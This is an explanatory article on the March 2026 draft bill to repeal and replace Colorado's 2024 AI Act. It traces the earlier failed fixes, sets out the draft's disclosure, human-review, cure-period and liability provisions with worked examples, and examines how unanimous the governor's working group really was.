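# Reactions to the March 2026 proposal to rewrite Colorado's AI Act

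## Why was Colorado rewriting its 2024 AI law?

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was a state law against discrimination by computer systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Colorado was the first state to pass such a broad law on artificial intelligence, but the law never took effect. On 17 March 2026, a working group appointed by Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, released a draft bill to repeal and replace the act (the March draft). Legislators turned that draft into SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026. Businesses, schools, hospitals, unions and civil rights groups had by then been arguing about the older law for nearly two years, and much of their reaction to the March draft is hard to understand without knowing about that dispute.

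### What the 2024 law required

Suppose a property company in Denver buys software that scores rental applicants, and a clerk rejects those with low scores. Under the law, the software's maker is the developer, and the property company, which uses it on people, is the deployer. Rejecting an applicant is a consequential decision, meaning one with a significant effect on a person's access to housing, education, work, lending, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or on their cost or terms. If the software unlawfully marks applicants down for their race, a disability or limited English, that is algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the text legislators passed, defined the term as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using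 an AI system. The discrimination did not have to be intentional, as The Colorado Sun (2024) pointed out when Polis signed the bill.

The law would have covered the software even with the clerk present. It applied to any system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. An output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome.

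Developers and deployers each had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This legal standard is familiar but vague, so legislators attached a list of tasks to it. A company that completed the tasks was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The software maker mostly had to give its customers documentation describing the training data, the known limitations, the tests it had run for discrimination and how a person should monitor the system. It also had to post a public statement about its high-risk products. If it learned that a product had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

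The property company had more to do. It needed a risk management program and, at least once a year, a written impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. It had to review each system yearly for discrimination, publish its own statement, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within 90 days. It also had to tell the applicant, before the decision, that it was using such a system. If it turned her down, it had to tell her the principal reasons, how the system had contributed, and the types and sources of data involved. She could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

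Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. They still had to provide the notices and the appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. A rejected tenant could not sue under it herself, though she kept any claims she had under other laws.

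### A signature "with reservations"

The law's main author was Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader. Representative Brianna Titone, a Democrat from Arvada, led the push for it in the House. Rodriguez had written it in tandem with a Connecticut senator so that other states could copy a shared model, but Connecticut's governor then announced that he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez went ahead alone, despite a request from the Polis administration to set up a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The House passed the bill 41–22 and the Senate 28–7 on 8 May 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

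Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed the law on 17 May and sent legislators a letter objecting to its "complex compliance regime" and to state-by-state regulation, which he thought would dampen innovation and competition. But he told reporters that the start date, 1 February 2026, left "ample time" for improvements. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) also quoted his hope that the law would further a national conversation.

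Industry wanted fixes too. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group with more than 300 member companies, told Polis that the definition of AI could describe all software. It also objected to the right to appeal, arguing that rejected applicants cannot know whether discrimination caused the result and so would appeal any decision that went against them. Consumer advocates worried instead that the law did too little. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, called the enforcement provisions "very weak" and the small-business exemption far too broad, though he thought the bill was about as good as he could have hoped for.

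Less than a month after the law was signed, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's chief author, Rodriguez, promised to revise it. Their open letter of 13 June 2024, addressed to "innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space", said they would narrow the definition of AI, put the burden on developers instead of small companies that use someone else's software, and replace advance disclosure with investigation after the fact (State of Colorado, 2024). Consumers would appeal to the attorney general instead of the deployer. These were large concessions, because advance disclosure and the appeal to the deployer were most of what a rejected tenant would have seen of the law.

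### Three attempts at repair

The first attempt was a legislative task force, with Rodriguez in the chair and Titone as vice chair. Its 26 members included lobbyists for the technology industry, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the state's AFL-CIO labor federation, consumer advocates and law professors. They met from August 2024 to January 2025 and did not produce a bill. In the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) they sorted the disputes by difficulty instead. They found apparent consensus on only "a handful of relatively minor" changes. The issues in firm disagreement included:

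- what counts as a substantial factor in a decision
- whether to keep a duty of care at all
- the small-business exemption
- the consumer's right to appeal
- whether companies should get a chance to cure a violation before the attorney general acts

That is a fair map of the fights that followed, in 2026 as well as 2025.

Rodriguez introduced a repair bill, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the legislative session ended. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), the bill would have removed the reasonable-care duty. It would also have delayed the most demanding requirements until 2027 and raised the exemption threshold to 100 workers, at least temporarily. At the committee hearing on 5 May, the technology association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill despite these concessions. TechNet, another industry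 group, and the state's bankers asked for amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral.

The Colorado Sun (2025) reported an exchange that partly explains why the bill failed. Rodriguez asked Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, the association would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill outright. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO complained that technology companies had received "90% of what they wanted" and still could not agree among themselves. Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who had served on the task force, called the bill a "last minute, poorly executed patch". Rodriguez then moved to kill his own bill, and the committee agreed by a vote of 5–2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025).

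Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress, all Democrats, wrote to legislators the same day asking them to postpone the law to January 2027. The legislature did not pass a delay before the session closed.

Polis put the AI law on the agenda of an August 2025 special session, which he had called mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million. Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*, which strongly favors the law, describes four competing bills and cites an Axios Denver count of roughly 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill alone. Rodriguez proposed to replace the 2024 law with a shorter disclosure law, and the most important part of his bill was a clause on liability.

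The Colorado General Assembly's draft, *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*, made the developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system had facilitated. Suppose a court awards the rejected tenant $100,000 for unlawful discrimination and finds the property company 90 percent at fault and the software maker 10 percent. If each pays only for its own fault, the software maker owes $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the full $100,000 from either company, and the one that pays has to try to recover the other's share. If the property company is bankrupt, the software maker bears the whole loss.

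This rule appeals to consumer advocates because a tenant cannot look inside the software to work out which firm went wrong, and she could collect without doing so. To a developer with thousands of customers, the rule means sharing liability for misconduct by any of them. The draft softened this with an exception, or safe harbor, that applied if the developer could prove that the deployer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had expressly forbidden it.

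By the night of Sunday 24 August, the sponsors believed they had a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that businesses disliked, which was to give each affected person a list of the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced the system's output. But he also offered an amendment that removed the safe harbor, and by Monday morning the deal had collapsed. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* quoted Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, as saying the change would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system. Titone said the deal failed because the technology companies "don't want to be responsible." According to Simon, Rodriguez withdrew the liability amendment, but too late to save the agreement. Each side blamed the other, but neither disputed that the deal failed over liability.

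Rodriguez rewrote the bill so that it only moved the start date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The bill passed the House 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that all but two of the "no" votes came from Democrats, a group of whom objected to any delay. Titone had taken her name off the bill. Business groups welcomed the extra time, as did associations of school boards and school executives, which said their members could not afford to comply by February. Polis signed the delay on 28 August.

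Simon saw the outcome as proof of the law's resilience, because 150 lobbyists had won only a few months' delay and every provision had survived. The provisions were all still in the text, but no company had yet had to comply with any of them, and the law's author had now tried twice to replace large parts of it.

### The pressure in March 2026

Polis gave the problem to his working group in October 2025, and the group published its draft the following March. MultiState's *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback* reports that the legislature had to adjourn by 13 May and that the 2024 law would take effect on 30 June. If legislators deadlocked again, the law would take effect as written. In theory, business groups therefore had more to fear from a deadlock than consumer groups did, although another postponement was possible.

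The Trump administration was also pressing Colorado to change the law. Congress had failed more than once to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, and on 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Colorado's is the only state law it singles out. Trump wrote that the ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The Colorado statute refers to "unlawful differential treatment or impact", but Trump left out "unlawful".

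An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Trump used this one to threaten states with lawsuits and funding cuts. He told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March, to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. On 24 April, after the March draft came out, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the company xAI over the 2024 law.

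People were also thinking about the departure of Palantir, a data and surveillance contractor and Colorado's largest publicly traded company. On 17 February 2026 it announced on X that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. The post gave no reason, and Polis said nobody had told him beforehand. He estimated that up to 600 people in Colorado worked for the company, directly or indirectly.

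Some people soon linked the move to the AI law. In March, The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reported that the law "has been blamed" for the move, without saying by whom. The day after the announcement, Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, joked on the Senate floor that Colorado was "replacing that industry with the prostitution industry," a reference to a pending bill to decriminalize sex work. The closest to direct evidence is in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026), which reported that a multibillion-dollar technology company leaving the state had cited the AI rules as a concern and compared them to the European Union's AI Act. The Gazette did not name the company, but the description fits Palantir.

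Palantir may have had other reasons to move. Activists had spent a year protesting at its Denver offices over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a 'risk factor' for tech firm* found concern about such protests in the company's annual report. Len Harris, a Colorado AFL-CIO organizer who had helped lead protests against the company, told CBS News that no single thing had driven Palantir away (*Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries*, 2026). Harris called the protests a big factor and the AI law "another point of pressure", and named weaker labor laws elsewhere as a further motive. The AI law may well have contributed to the decision, but the evidence that it caused the move is thin.

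## What did the March draft propose?

The working group proposed dropping the 2024 law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies would instead have to tell people when an automated system influenced an important decision about them. People who received an unfavorable decision could ask for corrections and a human review. Existing discrimination law would still apply. The new rules would start on 1 January 2027, six months after the 2024 law was due to take effect.

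Polis attached the bill text to his 17 March announcement, according to the news service MLex (2026). The terms below come from the copy on the Privacy World law blog, the AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). That copy is marked version "Kilo" and dated only March 2026, so it could include changes made after the text's release.

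The only sign of a change concerns contracts. The Sum & Substance reported that the released framework did not limit the enforceability of contract terms between deployer and developer, yet Kilo voids some clauses that shift liability. But Kilo also has a sentence preserving other contract terms, and the reporter may have been paraphrasing that. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Law's Bias Audit Requirements With Transparency Framework* and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* (2026), which both describe the release as having happened "on Tuesday", already list the ban on such clauses. Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026), published on 18 March, does not mention the ban, but it is short and omits much else. The text released on 17 March therefore very probably contained the ban, although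 smaller differences in wording remain possible.

### Which systems and decisions the draft covered

Suppose a Colorado bookkeeper applies for a job at a Denver trucking company. The company receives 300 applications and runs them through a ranking tool bought from a software maker. A recruiter reads the top 20. The tool ranks the bookkeeper 214th, so nobody reads her application, and the company rejects her.

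The ranking tool is automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The working group defined this as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to generate output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It listed rankings and scores among the outputs. In one respect this is broader than the 2024 law, which covered only systems that infer from their inputs how to generate an output. The employment lawyers Argento and Gordon pointed out in *Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Law Could Be on the Chopping Block* that the new wording would cover many automated processes that did not count as AI before. A fixed formula that gives applicants two points for each year of experience is probably one of them.

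The definition excluded basic software such as firewalls, calculators and spell-checkers, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It also excluded tools that only summarize, translate, organize or route information for a person to review. Chatbots were excluded if nobody marketed or configured them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibited using them for such decisions. A syndicated news report on ArcaMax summarized this as meaning that ChatGPT would not be affected.

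The 2024 law had a similar list of exempt technologies, but a company lost the exemption if it used one of them as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The draft had no such condition, as the law firm Covington & Burling noted in *Colorado Officials Push to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Suppose the recruiter had pasted all 300 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asked it to rank them, in breach of the chatbot's terms. Under the draft, the company might have had no duties to the bookkeeper. That depends on how one reads "intended" in the exemption, since the recruiter intended this use but the chatbot's maker did not.

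Companies had duties only if they used ADMT to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output had to be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) in the decision, and it had to affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses did not count. The 2024 law required only that the output assisted the decision and could alter the result, so Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) called the new test a higher bar.

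The bookkeeper's case meets that test because the ranking determined whose applications the recruiter read. But suppose the recruiter had read all 300 applications and picked his finalists before checking the ranking, which did not change his mind. The draft probably would not apply, because the ranking did not affect the result. Under the 2024 law, it might have been enough that the ranking could have done so. A rejected applicant cannot tell which way the recruiter used the ranking. The working group's draft would allow the attorney general to clarify the test by rule, including with presumptions and "objective indicators". The working group also wrote that an output can affect the outcome by "meaningfully altering how the decision is made", which may make the test somewhat easier to meet than it first appears.

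The decision had to fall within one of seven domains:

- education
- employment
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

The 2024 law also covered an eighth area, legal services, which the working group dropped. The draft covered refusals, as well as prices or other terms bad enough that they were likely to shut a person out or seriously limit her access.

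The draft expressly protected employees and job applicants. It also protected people who live elsewhere but seek an opportunity in Colorado, while the 2024 law protected only Colorado residents. If the bookkeeper lived in Wyoming, she would have had rights only under the draft.

The working group's draft excluded "low-stakes or routine" decisions, such as scheduling, classroom personalization, customer service triage and workflow management. Tools that book interview slots or email rejections would be excluded, for example. The exclusion applied only where the activity did not materially affect anyone's eligibility, pay, price or access, so it probably removed little that the main definition would have covered.

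The draft excluded advertising, marketing, search and content moderation without that condition. It would therefore not cover software that decides who sees the trucking company's job advertisement, even if the software hardly ever showed the advertisement to women. Existing discrimination law might still apply. The draft also exempted fraud prevention and cybersecurity, except for facial recognition used for anything beyond confirming a person's identity.

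### What the two companies would have to do beforehand

The software maker would have to give the trucking company a general statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring it and reviewing its output. It would also have to supply the information the company needed for its notices to applicants. It could withhold trade secrets if it told the company it was doing so. If it released a new version likely to change the rankings materially, it would have to notify the company within a "reasonable time".

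These duties applied only if the maker had marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. A company that built a ranking tool purely for its own use would not be a developer, but it would still have a deployer's duties toward applicants.

All of this amounts to a good instruction manual. The original law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), also required the maker to explain how it had tested the tool for discrimination and checked its data for bias, and what it had done to reduce the risk. The draft dropped those requirements, along with the maker's duties to publish a statement and to warn the attorney general about discrimination.

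The draft also narrowed the risks a maker had to disclose, from those "known or reasonably foreseeable" under the 2024 law to known ones only. A maker whose ranking tool marked down older applicants would have to tell the trucking company if it had found this in testing, but not if it had never run the test. This gave makers a reason not to test their tools, although discrimination law gave them a reason to do so.

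The trucking company's preparatory work would shrink even more. It would no longer need a risk management program, a yearly impact assessment, a yearly review for discrimination or a public statement about its systems. Its remaining duty would be to keep records showing its compliance for three years after each decision, and the software maker would have a similar duty. The draft would also remove the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, which only excused them from tasks that the draft would abolish for everyone.

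Fisher Phillips called the tasks the draft would abolish bias audits, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) also referred to audit requirements. Those terms are loose, because the 2024 law let a company do its own assessment instead of hiring an outside auditor. Fisher Phillips still advised employers to keep auditing their hiring tools, since discrimination would remain illegal and applicants were filing more lawsuits over AI screening.

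### What the applicant would learn, and when

Under the 2024 law, the trucking company's advance notice to the bookkeeper had to include the system's purpose, a plain-language description of the system and the company's contact details. If the state privacy law applied, the company also had to tell her about her right to opt out of automated profiling.

Under the draft, the company would only have to tell her that it used covered ADMT for consequential decisions and how she could learn more. It could put a link to this notice on the page where she applied and use the same wording for every applicant. The draft required notice "when a deployer uses" the technology. Law and the Workplace (2026), an employment law blog, took this to mean notice before the company used the tool, though the draft's wording was less definite.

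The bookkeeper's rejection is an adverse outcome, which the working group defined as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces a person's access to a covered opportunity or service, or that gives her materially worse terms. The company would then have 30 calendar days to send her:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it
- a simple way to request the tool's name, version and maker, and the types and sources of personal data that it used
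- instructions for requesting her personal data and correcting errors
- instructions for requesting human review or reconsideration, "if available"

The 2024 law set no deadline in days, but it entitled the rejected applicant to the principal reasons for the decision, and she did not have to ask for the types and sources of data used. She might have learned from a letter under that law that the tool ranked her 214th out of 300, mainly because it found only two years of bookkeeping experience in her file.

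Under the draft, the company could write to her that it had used a ranking tool to choose which applications to read and had not selected hers. She would have to write back to learn what data the tool had used, and she might never learn why it ranked her so low. Some summaries did not clearly separate what the letter had to contain from what she would have to request. Fisher Phillips, for instance, listed the categories of data as part of the letter, but Kilo only required the letter to include instructions for requesting them.

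Attorney General Weiser might have narrowed the gap. The working group wanted him to adopt rules on the contents of these letters, with examples for different sectors, by 31 December 2026, and to hold at least one public meeting. The Sum & Substance observed that the deadline fell only days before term limits would force him out of office. The whole act, including the instruction to make rules, was also not due to take effect until 1 January 2027, one day after the deadline. Legislators could have fixed this easily by giving the rulemaking section an earlier start date.

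### Correcting the data and asking for a person

Suppose the bookkeeper asks for her data and finds that the tool credited her with two years of experience instead of twelve. She could ask the company to correct the error, but she could not demand a better score, because the working group excluded opinions, predictions, scores and "protected evaluations" from the right to correction. She would need a human review to reopen the decision, since the correction would not do so by itself.

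She may not even have been able to enforce the correction. The working group tied the right to the Colorado Privacy Act. According to Argento and Gordon, that law's obligations covered consumer data but not data about applicants or employees, and they thought the draft left it unclear whether the obligations would extend to job applicants. The draft counted applicants as consumers, so the group presumably meant to include the bookkeeper, but it did not explain how the two laws fit together.

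Her right to a human review was better defined than in the 2024 law, and easier for a company to refuse. The working group defined meaningful human review as review by a designated person with authority to change the decision, who:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training for the task
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output

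A recruiter would fail this test if he confirmed the bookkeeper's rejection after checking only that she ranked 214th. To pass, he would have to read her application. The 2024 law required an appeal with human review but did not describe what the reviewer had to do.

However, the draft required the company to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law required a review if it was "technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for example because delay could endanger their life.

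If all 280 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened asked for a review, and each review took 15 minutes, the work would take 70 hours. That is plainly feasible, so the 2024 law would probably have required it. Under the March draft, the company could argue that spending nearly two working weeks on applicants for a single job is not commercially reasonable. The working group did not define "commercially reasonable," so the bookkeeper's chances of getting a review would depend on the employer's judgment and on any rules the attorney general wrote.

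Businesses and schools had wanted some limit like this. Some had warned that appeals under the 2024 law would occupy most of their staff, The Sum & Substance reported. The bill introduced in May kept the phrase. *SB 189* (Rice, 2026), which compares that bill with the 2024 law, described the change as narrowing the right to appeal.

### Enforcement and the right to cure

If the trucking company never sent its letter, the bookkeeper could not sue over that, because the draft created no new private right of action (a right for individuals to sue under a law themselves). She could complain to the attorney general, who alone could enforce the new rules, as under the 2024 law. She could still sue under other laws, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and the company could not defend itself by showing that it had sent every notice on time.

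The main change was a right to cure. The attorney general would first have to notify the company in writing of the alleged violation, and the company would have 90 days to fix it and explain how it had done so. If it did, he could not seek civil penalties for that violation, although he could still ask a court for an order to prevent future ones. If he wrote on 1 March, the company could send the bookkeeper her letter as late as 30 May, by which time someone else would probably have the job, and pay no fine.

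Under the draft, the attorney general did not have to offer the 90-day cure period if he could show that the company had broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. If he discovered a violation during an enforcement action and the company fixed it within 90 days, a court could count that in the company's favor when setting penalties. Legislators later shortened the cure period to 60 days in SB 26-189.

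The 2024 law also gave companies a defense if they corrected their mistakes, but it required more of them than the draft did. A company had to find and fix the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or its own internal review, and it had to follow a recognized risk management framework. Under the draft, a company could wait until the attorney general wrote to it before acting, provided that it had not broken the law knowingly or repeatedly.

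### Who would pay for discrimination

Suppose the bookkeeper is 61 and can show that the tool marked down older applicants. She sues under existing discrimination law, and a court awards her $200,000. The draft would divide responsibility between the software maker and the trucking company according to their relative fault. If the court found the maker 75 percent at fault, the maker would owe $150,000 and the trucking company $50,000.

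The working group proposed this in response to the dispute over joint and several liability that had caused the August 2025 deal to fail. Under the draft, if the maker went bankrupt, the bookkeeper might recover only the trucking company's $50,000. The draft created no new joint and several liability but kept any that existing law already allowed.

The maker would be liable only if the trucking company had used the tool as the maker intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for, and if the tool had materially influenced the decision. If the maker had sold the tool for assigning training courses to existing staff, and the trucking company had used it to choose whom to hire, the maker would not be liable under these provisions. The trucking company would still be liable for its own conduct. The 2024 law gave developers and deployers separate duties and did not divide liability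 under discrimination law between them. StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law* was therefore wrong to report that the original law had placed blame "solely on one party".

The working group's draft also limited indemnity clauses, contract terms that make one company pay for another's legal liability. It voided them to the extent that they protected a company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Without this limit, a large software maker could require every customer to cover the maker's share of any award, and dividing fault between them would have little effect. A maker that had met its documentation duties could still enforce an indemnity clause if a customer misused the tool. Either company could also buy insurance against its share.

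### Special terms for hospitals, insurers, lenders and schools

The draft gave health care providers its broadest exemption. It mostly did not apply to organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to companies providing services to them. They would still have to give patients a general notice that they used advanced technologies, but could include it in their usual notice of patients' rights.

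A hospital that used automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to help decide to refuse a patient financial assistance would have had to tell the patient, among other things, what role the tool played, what types of information were used, and how to correct errors and ask for human review. The hospital could provide this information before or after the refusal.

The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote that the draft expanded the health care exemption, while another firm, Covington, wrote that it limited the exemption to organizations that gave patients notice. Covington is right that the notice requirement was new, but Shook's description is closer to the practical effect. The 2024 law exempted only health care recommendations that were not high-risk and that a provider had to take action to implement, whereas the draft exempted most of what a hospital does with patients.

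Insurers were already subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms and consumer data. The 2024 law treated insurers covered by that separate law as compliant, and the draft did the same for the practice of insurance. But the draft did not exempt insurers or health care providers when they hired people. The bookkeeper would have had the same rights if she had applied to a hospital or an insurance company instead of a trucking company.

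The draft was arguably worse for lenders than the 2024 law, which treated banks and credit unions as compliant if regulators examined them under equally strict rules on AI. The draft removed that exemption. Instead, it let lenders that already had to send a federal notice about a credit decision add the Colorado information to that notice.

Schools could use the procedures they already had under FERPA, the federal student records law. They could send notices through the same channels and handle corrections through their existing process for amending student records. For reconsideration, they could use a district's complaint or appeal process, as long as parents or adult students had a reasonable way to request it.

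### What the draft dropped, kept and added

| Change | Provision | Effect of the March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Duty of reasonable care | Companies rely on existing discrimination law |
| Dropped | Risk programs, impact assessments and yearly reviews | Deployers keep compliance records only |
| Dropped | Public statements and reports of discrimination to the attorney general | No replacement |
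| Dropped | Principal reasons for an adverse decision | Description of the decision and the tool's role |
| Dropped | Legal services | Seven domains instead of eight |
| Kept, but reduced | Developer's documentation | No account of bias testing; known risks only |
| Kept, but reduced | Notice of automated decisions | A general notice or link is enough |
| Kept, but changed | Human review | Stricter standard for reviewers, but only if "commercially reasonable" |
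| Kept | Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Still no private right of action |
| Added | Deadline for the letter after an adverse outcome | 30 calendar days |
| Added | Right to cure | 90 days, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Added | Division of fault | Each company answers for its share; some indemnity clauses are void |

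## How unanimous was the working group's vote?

Polis announced on 17 March 2026 that his working group had reached a "unanimous agreement" on AI policy. This was accurate if he meant that every voting member agreed to send the March draft to the legislature. No news report mentions a vote against it, but nearly all the members requested changes, so they had not agreed on a final text.

The governor's office acknowledged some of this in the text of its press release, but not in the headline. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) gives the headline, which ended "Delivers Unanimous Support for Revised Policy Framework". MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted a passage from the text that described a framework agreed upon "with refinements to be addressed during the legislative process".

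### Who was in the group

Polis convened the working group with a letter dated 13 October 2025, about six weeks after he signed the bill delaying the 2024 law. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* reported that it would have 18 members from three blocs: developers of AI technology, companies and agencies that use it, and labor and advocacy groups that had generally pushed for tighter oversight. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025) counted 19 members and two more without votes, and neither outlet explained the difference.

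The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a party to the dispute, helped design the process for settling it. In August it had proposed a new working group overseen by a mediator, and The Denver Post noted that Polis's version was similar. Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*, from May 2026, reported that Polis had convened the group on the Chamber's recommendation. Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, told The Gazette that she had suggested using a professional facilitator a year earlier, and the new group was going to have one. The Chamber's role does not mean the process favored business, since the advocates had their own bloc.

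The 2024 task force had included four lawmakers as well as lobbyists. Only five of its 26 members, including Furman, joined the new group. According to The Gazette, the new group had no lawmakers or lobbyists, although two of its members ran business associations with a large stake in the law.

In his letter, Polis asked the group for "evidence-based policy solutions" that would reduce bias, avoid ambiguity, encourage economic growth and fit national standards. He told members to study laws in other states, including California, and to consider enforcement together with the obligations they placed on companies. Furman thought enforcement was still the main sticking point. She called the schedule "aggressive" and said she would support postponing the 2024 law again if the group failed.

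The press coverage does not include a full list of members. *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, Coltrain and Klamann's Denver Post story on the March release, identified four. The Gazette identified a fifth, Roger Gose, and IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* identified a sixth, Brittany Morris Saunders.

| Member | Position | Reported vote on the March draft |
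|---|---|---|
| Adam Burrows | Co-founder, Range Ventures, a Denver venture capital firm | Yes, without changes |
| Loren Furman | President, Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Form of vote not reported |
| Roger Gose | Technology director, Garfield County school district; also represented the Colorado Association of School Executives | Form of vote not reported |
| Marissa Molina | Policy and communications chief, Community Economic Defense Project | Form of vote not reported |
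| Brittany Morris Saunders | President, Colorado Technology Association | Yes with targeted revisions |
| Anaya Robinson | American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado | Form of vote not reported |

These six made up about a third of the group. None came from a union, a hospital or a large technology company. The governor's office said hospitals and large and small technology companies had representatives, and The Sum & Substance said business and technology groups often sat across the table from civil rights and labor groups. But the reports did not name those other representatives, so it is hard to tell how evenly Polis balanced the three blocs.

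### Five months of private talks

The group held its first, organizational meeting on 16 October 2025 and did most of its work in private. Burrows and Sam Gilman acted as go-betweens for the business and consumer groups. Gilman worked for the Community Economic Defense Project, a nonprofit that helps people facing eviction, where Molina also worked. The Gazette did not report whether Gilman had a vote.

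"We were pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided," Burrows told the newspaper. He said the two sides had disagreed most about liability and enforcement, which had taken hundreds of hours of discussion. Both disputes dated from the earlier negotiations. The group met more often once the legislative session began in January and, according to The Sum & Substance, concentrated on liability, appeals and several definitions.

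Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* reported in May that members said they had met for six months and looked at 11 drafts. The first meeting was only five months before Polis's announcement, so they were either rounding up or counting some later work. The copy of the March draft on the Privacy World blog is labeled "Kilo", the word for K in the spelling alphabet that pilots use. K is the eleventh letter, so if the group named its drafts in order from Alpha, Kilo was the eleventh and last. This makes it more likely that the copy matches the text Polis released.

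The group postponed its final vote several times. Coltrain and Klamann reported that one late question was whether to exempt hospitals and the insurance industry completely. The draft still covered hiring in both industries. Furman said that talks on other parts of the policy went so far into the night of Monday 16 March that she suggested another delay. Polis announced the agreement the next day.

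That schedule probably explains some of the conditional votes. A member who still disliked a clause on Monday night could either hold up the whole draft or approve it and ask for the clause to change later. A delay would have hurt both sides, since the legislature had only eight weeks left to pass a bill.

### What a "yes" meant

Coltrain and Klamann reported that the group adopted the framework but that nearly every participant also voted for "targeted revisions", meaning they wanted amendments. Burrows told them he was one of the few who had voted for the framework as written. The Colorado Technology Association said in a statement to The Colorado Sun (2026) that it had voted to move the framework forward based on "targeted revisions". Representative Titone, who was not in the room, had also heard that many of the yes votes came with caveats.

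Two members who both vote for the draft can want opposite changes to it. Suppose a software company's representative approves the draft but wants to cut the documents that developers must give their customers. A tenants' advocate also approves it, but wants developers to disclose the results of their tests for discrimination, as the 2024 law required. Both votes count toward a unanimous result. Legislators could satisfy one member but not both, and leaving the draft unchanged would disappoint both.

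None of the March news reports on the vote listed the requests or gave a tally of the conditional votes. The requests may have ranged from clearer wording to reopening liability or enforcement. Even the members did not have a complete list on the day of the announcement. The framework "isn't a completely finished product," Furman told Coltrain and Klamann. "We're still getting some revisions coming in."

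Some evidence suggests that the requests came from both sides. The technology association made some of them, and Law Week Colorado's *New draft poised to replace Colorado AI Act*, published before the bill's introduction, reported that consumer advocates also had reservations and had suggested that targeted revisions might be needed. It did not identify the advocates or specify whether they had sat on the working group.

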